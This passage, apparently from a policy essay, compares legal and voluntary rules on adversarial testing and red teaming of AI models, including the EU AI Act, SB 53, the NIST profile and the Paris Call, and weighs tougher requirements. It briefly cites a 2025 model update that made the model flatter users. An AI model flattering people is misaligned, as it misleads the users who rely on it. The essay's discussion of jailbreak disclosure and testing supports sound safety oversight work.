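| NIST profile | Advice | Focus on testing before release, with monitoring afterwards | Suggests diverse teams |
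| US framework | Voluntary | Access before release | Government |
| Paris Call | Declaration | No deadlines | Outsiders "where appropriate" |

*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to find and reduce systemic risks. These are risks large enough to affect the whole EU market. Under a recital to the Act, providers should do this especially before they first place a model on the market, and they may use "internal or independent external testing". A company could therefore use only its own staff, whatever their backgrounds, without breaking Article 55.

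The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) goes further and commits companies that sign it to evaluating models "along the entire model lifecycle". They run a full assessment before release and lighter tests at trigger points they define in advance, much like the hospital's list of triggers. The Code is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will assume a company that follows it is complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. The Commission's powers to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

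Signatories must also bring in independent evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions, for models already shown to be comparably safe to another model and for companies that can't find a suitable evaluator after a reasonable effort. Evaluators need academic or professional technical expertise, which is sensible for the risks the Code concentrates on, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. But the Code doesn't require evaluators to have varied backgrounds, and a Korean graduate wouldn't qualify just by recognising *jibangdae* prejudice.

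SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it "at least once per year". When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The developer may truthfully report that none were. It is also debatable which updates count as substantial modifications. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 probably would not have counted, and flattery probably would not have counted as a catastrophic risk.

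METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) records that twelve companies had already published such frameworks by December 2025. The main change for companies covered by SB 53 is that they can now be fined for ignoring their own frameworks.

Of these texts, only the NIST profile clearly recommends demographic variety. It says that "demographically and interdisciplinarily diverse" red teams can be used to find a system's flaws in the different settings where people will use it, and that red teams should understand the social and cultural side of those settings. This recommendation is close to the second and third claims about red teaming, but it is voluntary. The profile also notes that red teaming can take place after release, though its section on red teaming focuses on the period before release.

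The US framework of June 2026 is harder to assess. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes an order that asks developers to give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare argues that the government has created one in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release details. Outsiders therefore can't tell who tests the models or whether anyone retests them when they change.

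Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and promised outside testing "where appropriate." Each signatory can decide when testing is appropriate.

These texts mainly cover developers of the most powerful models. They may require the hospital's supplier to test whether its model helps with biological weapons. But the hospital can choose whether to have a Tamil-speaking patient test the chatbot, unless medical or other product rules require it.

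### Should the law require more?

One objection to a stricter law is that companies would run tests that satisfy inspectors but do little to improve security. If the law required a test every three months, a company could replay old attacks, most of which fail against almost any changed model. It could meet a requirement for a diverse team by hiring ten people from ten countries and giving them all the same script.

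The objection is strong against rules that count activities, but weaker against rules that require companies to publish how they tested, including who the evaluators were and what instructions they had. Outsiders could then see that the ten people had worked from one script. Disclosure is also preferable to a quota for demographic variety, because no study has yet counted how many distinct failures a varied team adds. Published results from many companies would help supply that evidence.

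Cost is also a fair concern, and the EU has partly conceded this. In its 2026 regulation, it acknowledged that delays in preparing standards and national authorities had made the burden of the rules for high-risk systems "heavier than expected". It also softened a duty to train staff in AI, partly because of the burden on smaller companies. Cost is less of a problem for the testing duties in Article 55, because they apply to what the European Commission calls a "small number of providers". Paying all 20 participants in the Korean study cost $760, which is trivial for such a company, although organising the sessions and supporting the participants would have cost far more. But a small clinic might give up its chatbot if the law treated it like OpenAI.

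The danger of leaks deserves more weight than companies' complaints about paperwork. To find out what a model can do, outside evaluators may need a version with few safeguards, which would also be valuable to a thief. They will also learn about unfixed jailbreaks. Longpre and Appel acknowledge that publishing a flaw early is riskier when it also affects other companies' models. This may justify keeping the flaw secret even after one company has fixed it, but not indefinitely. A coordination centre could warn the other companies and set a publication date, though it would need to protect its list of unfixed flaws well.

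A company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient, although defenders of voluntary rules can point out that companies opened bounties and published safety frameworks without being forced to. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the Future of Life Institute's finding that the largest AI companies have weakened key commitments while their models have become more powerful. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, but says that companies' frameworks sometimes lack "genuinely independent audits". The institute has long argued for regulation, so its grades are not neutral, but anyone can check whether a published promise has changed.

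The strongest case is for legal duties that cost little and are hard to fake, such as a safe harbour that covers model testing, a public address for reports, and notice to customers before a model changes. The hospital can get some of these without a law by writing them into its contract with the supplier. The contract can also permit its patients and pharmacists to attack the model without losing the account.
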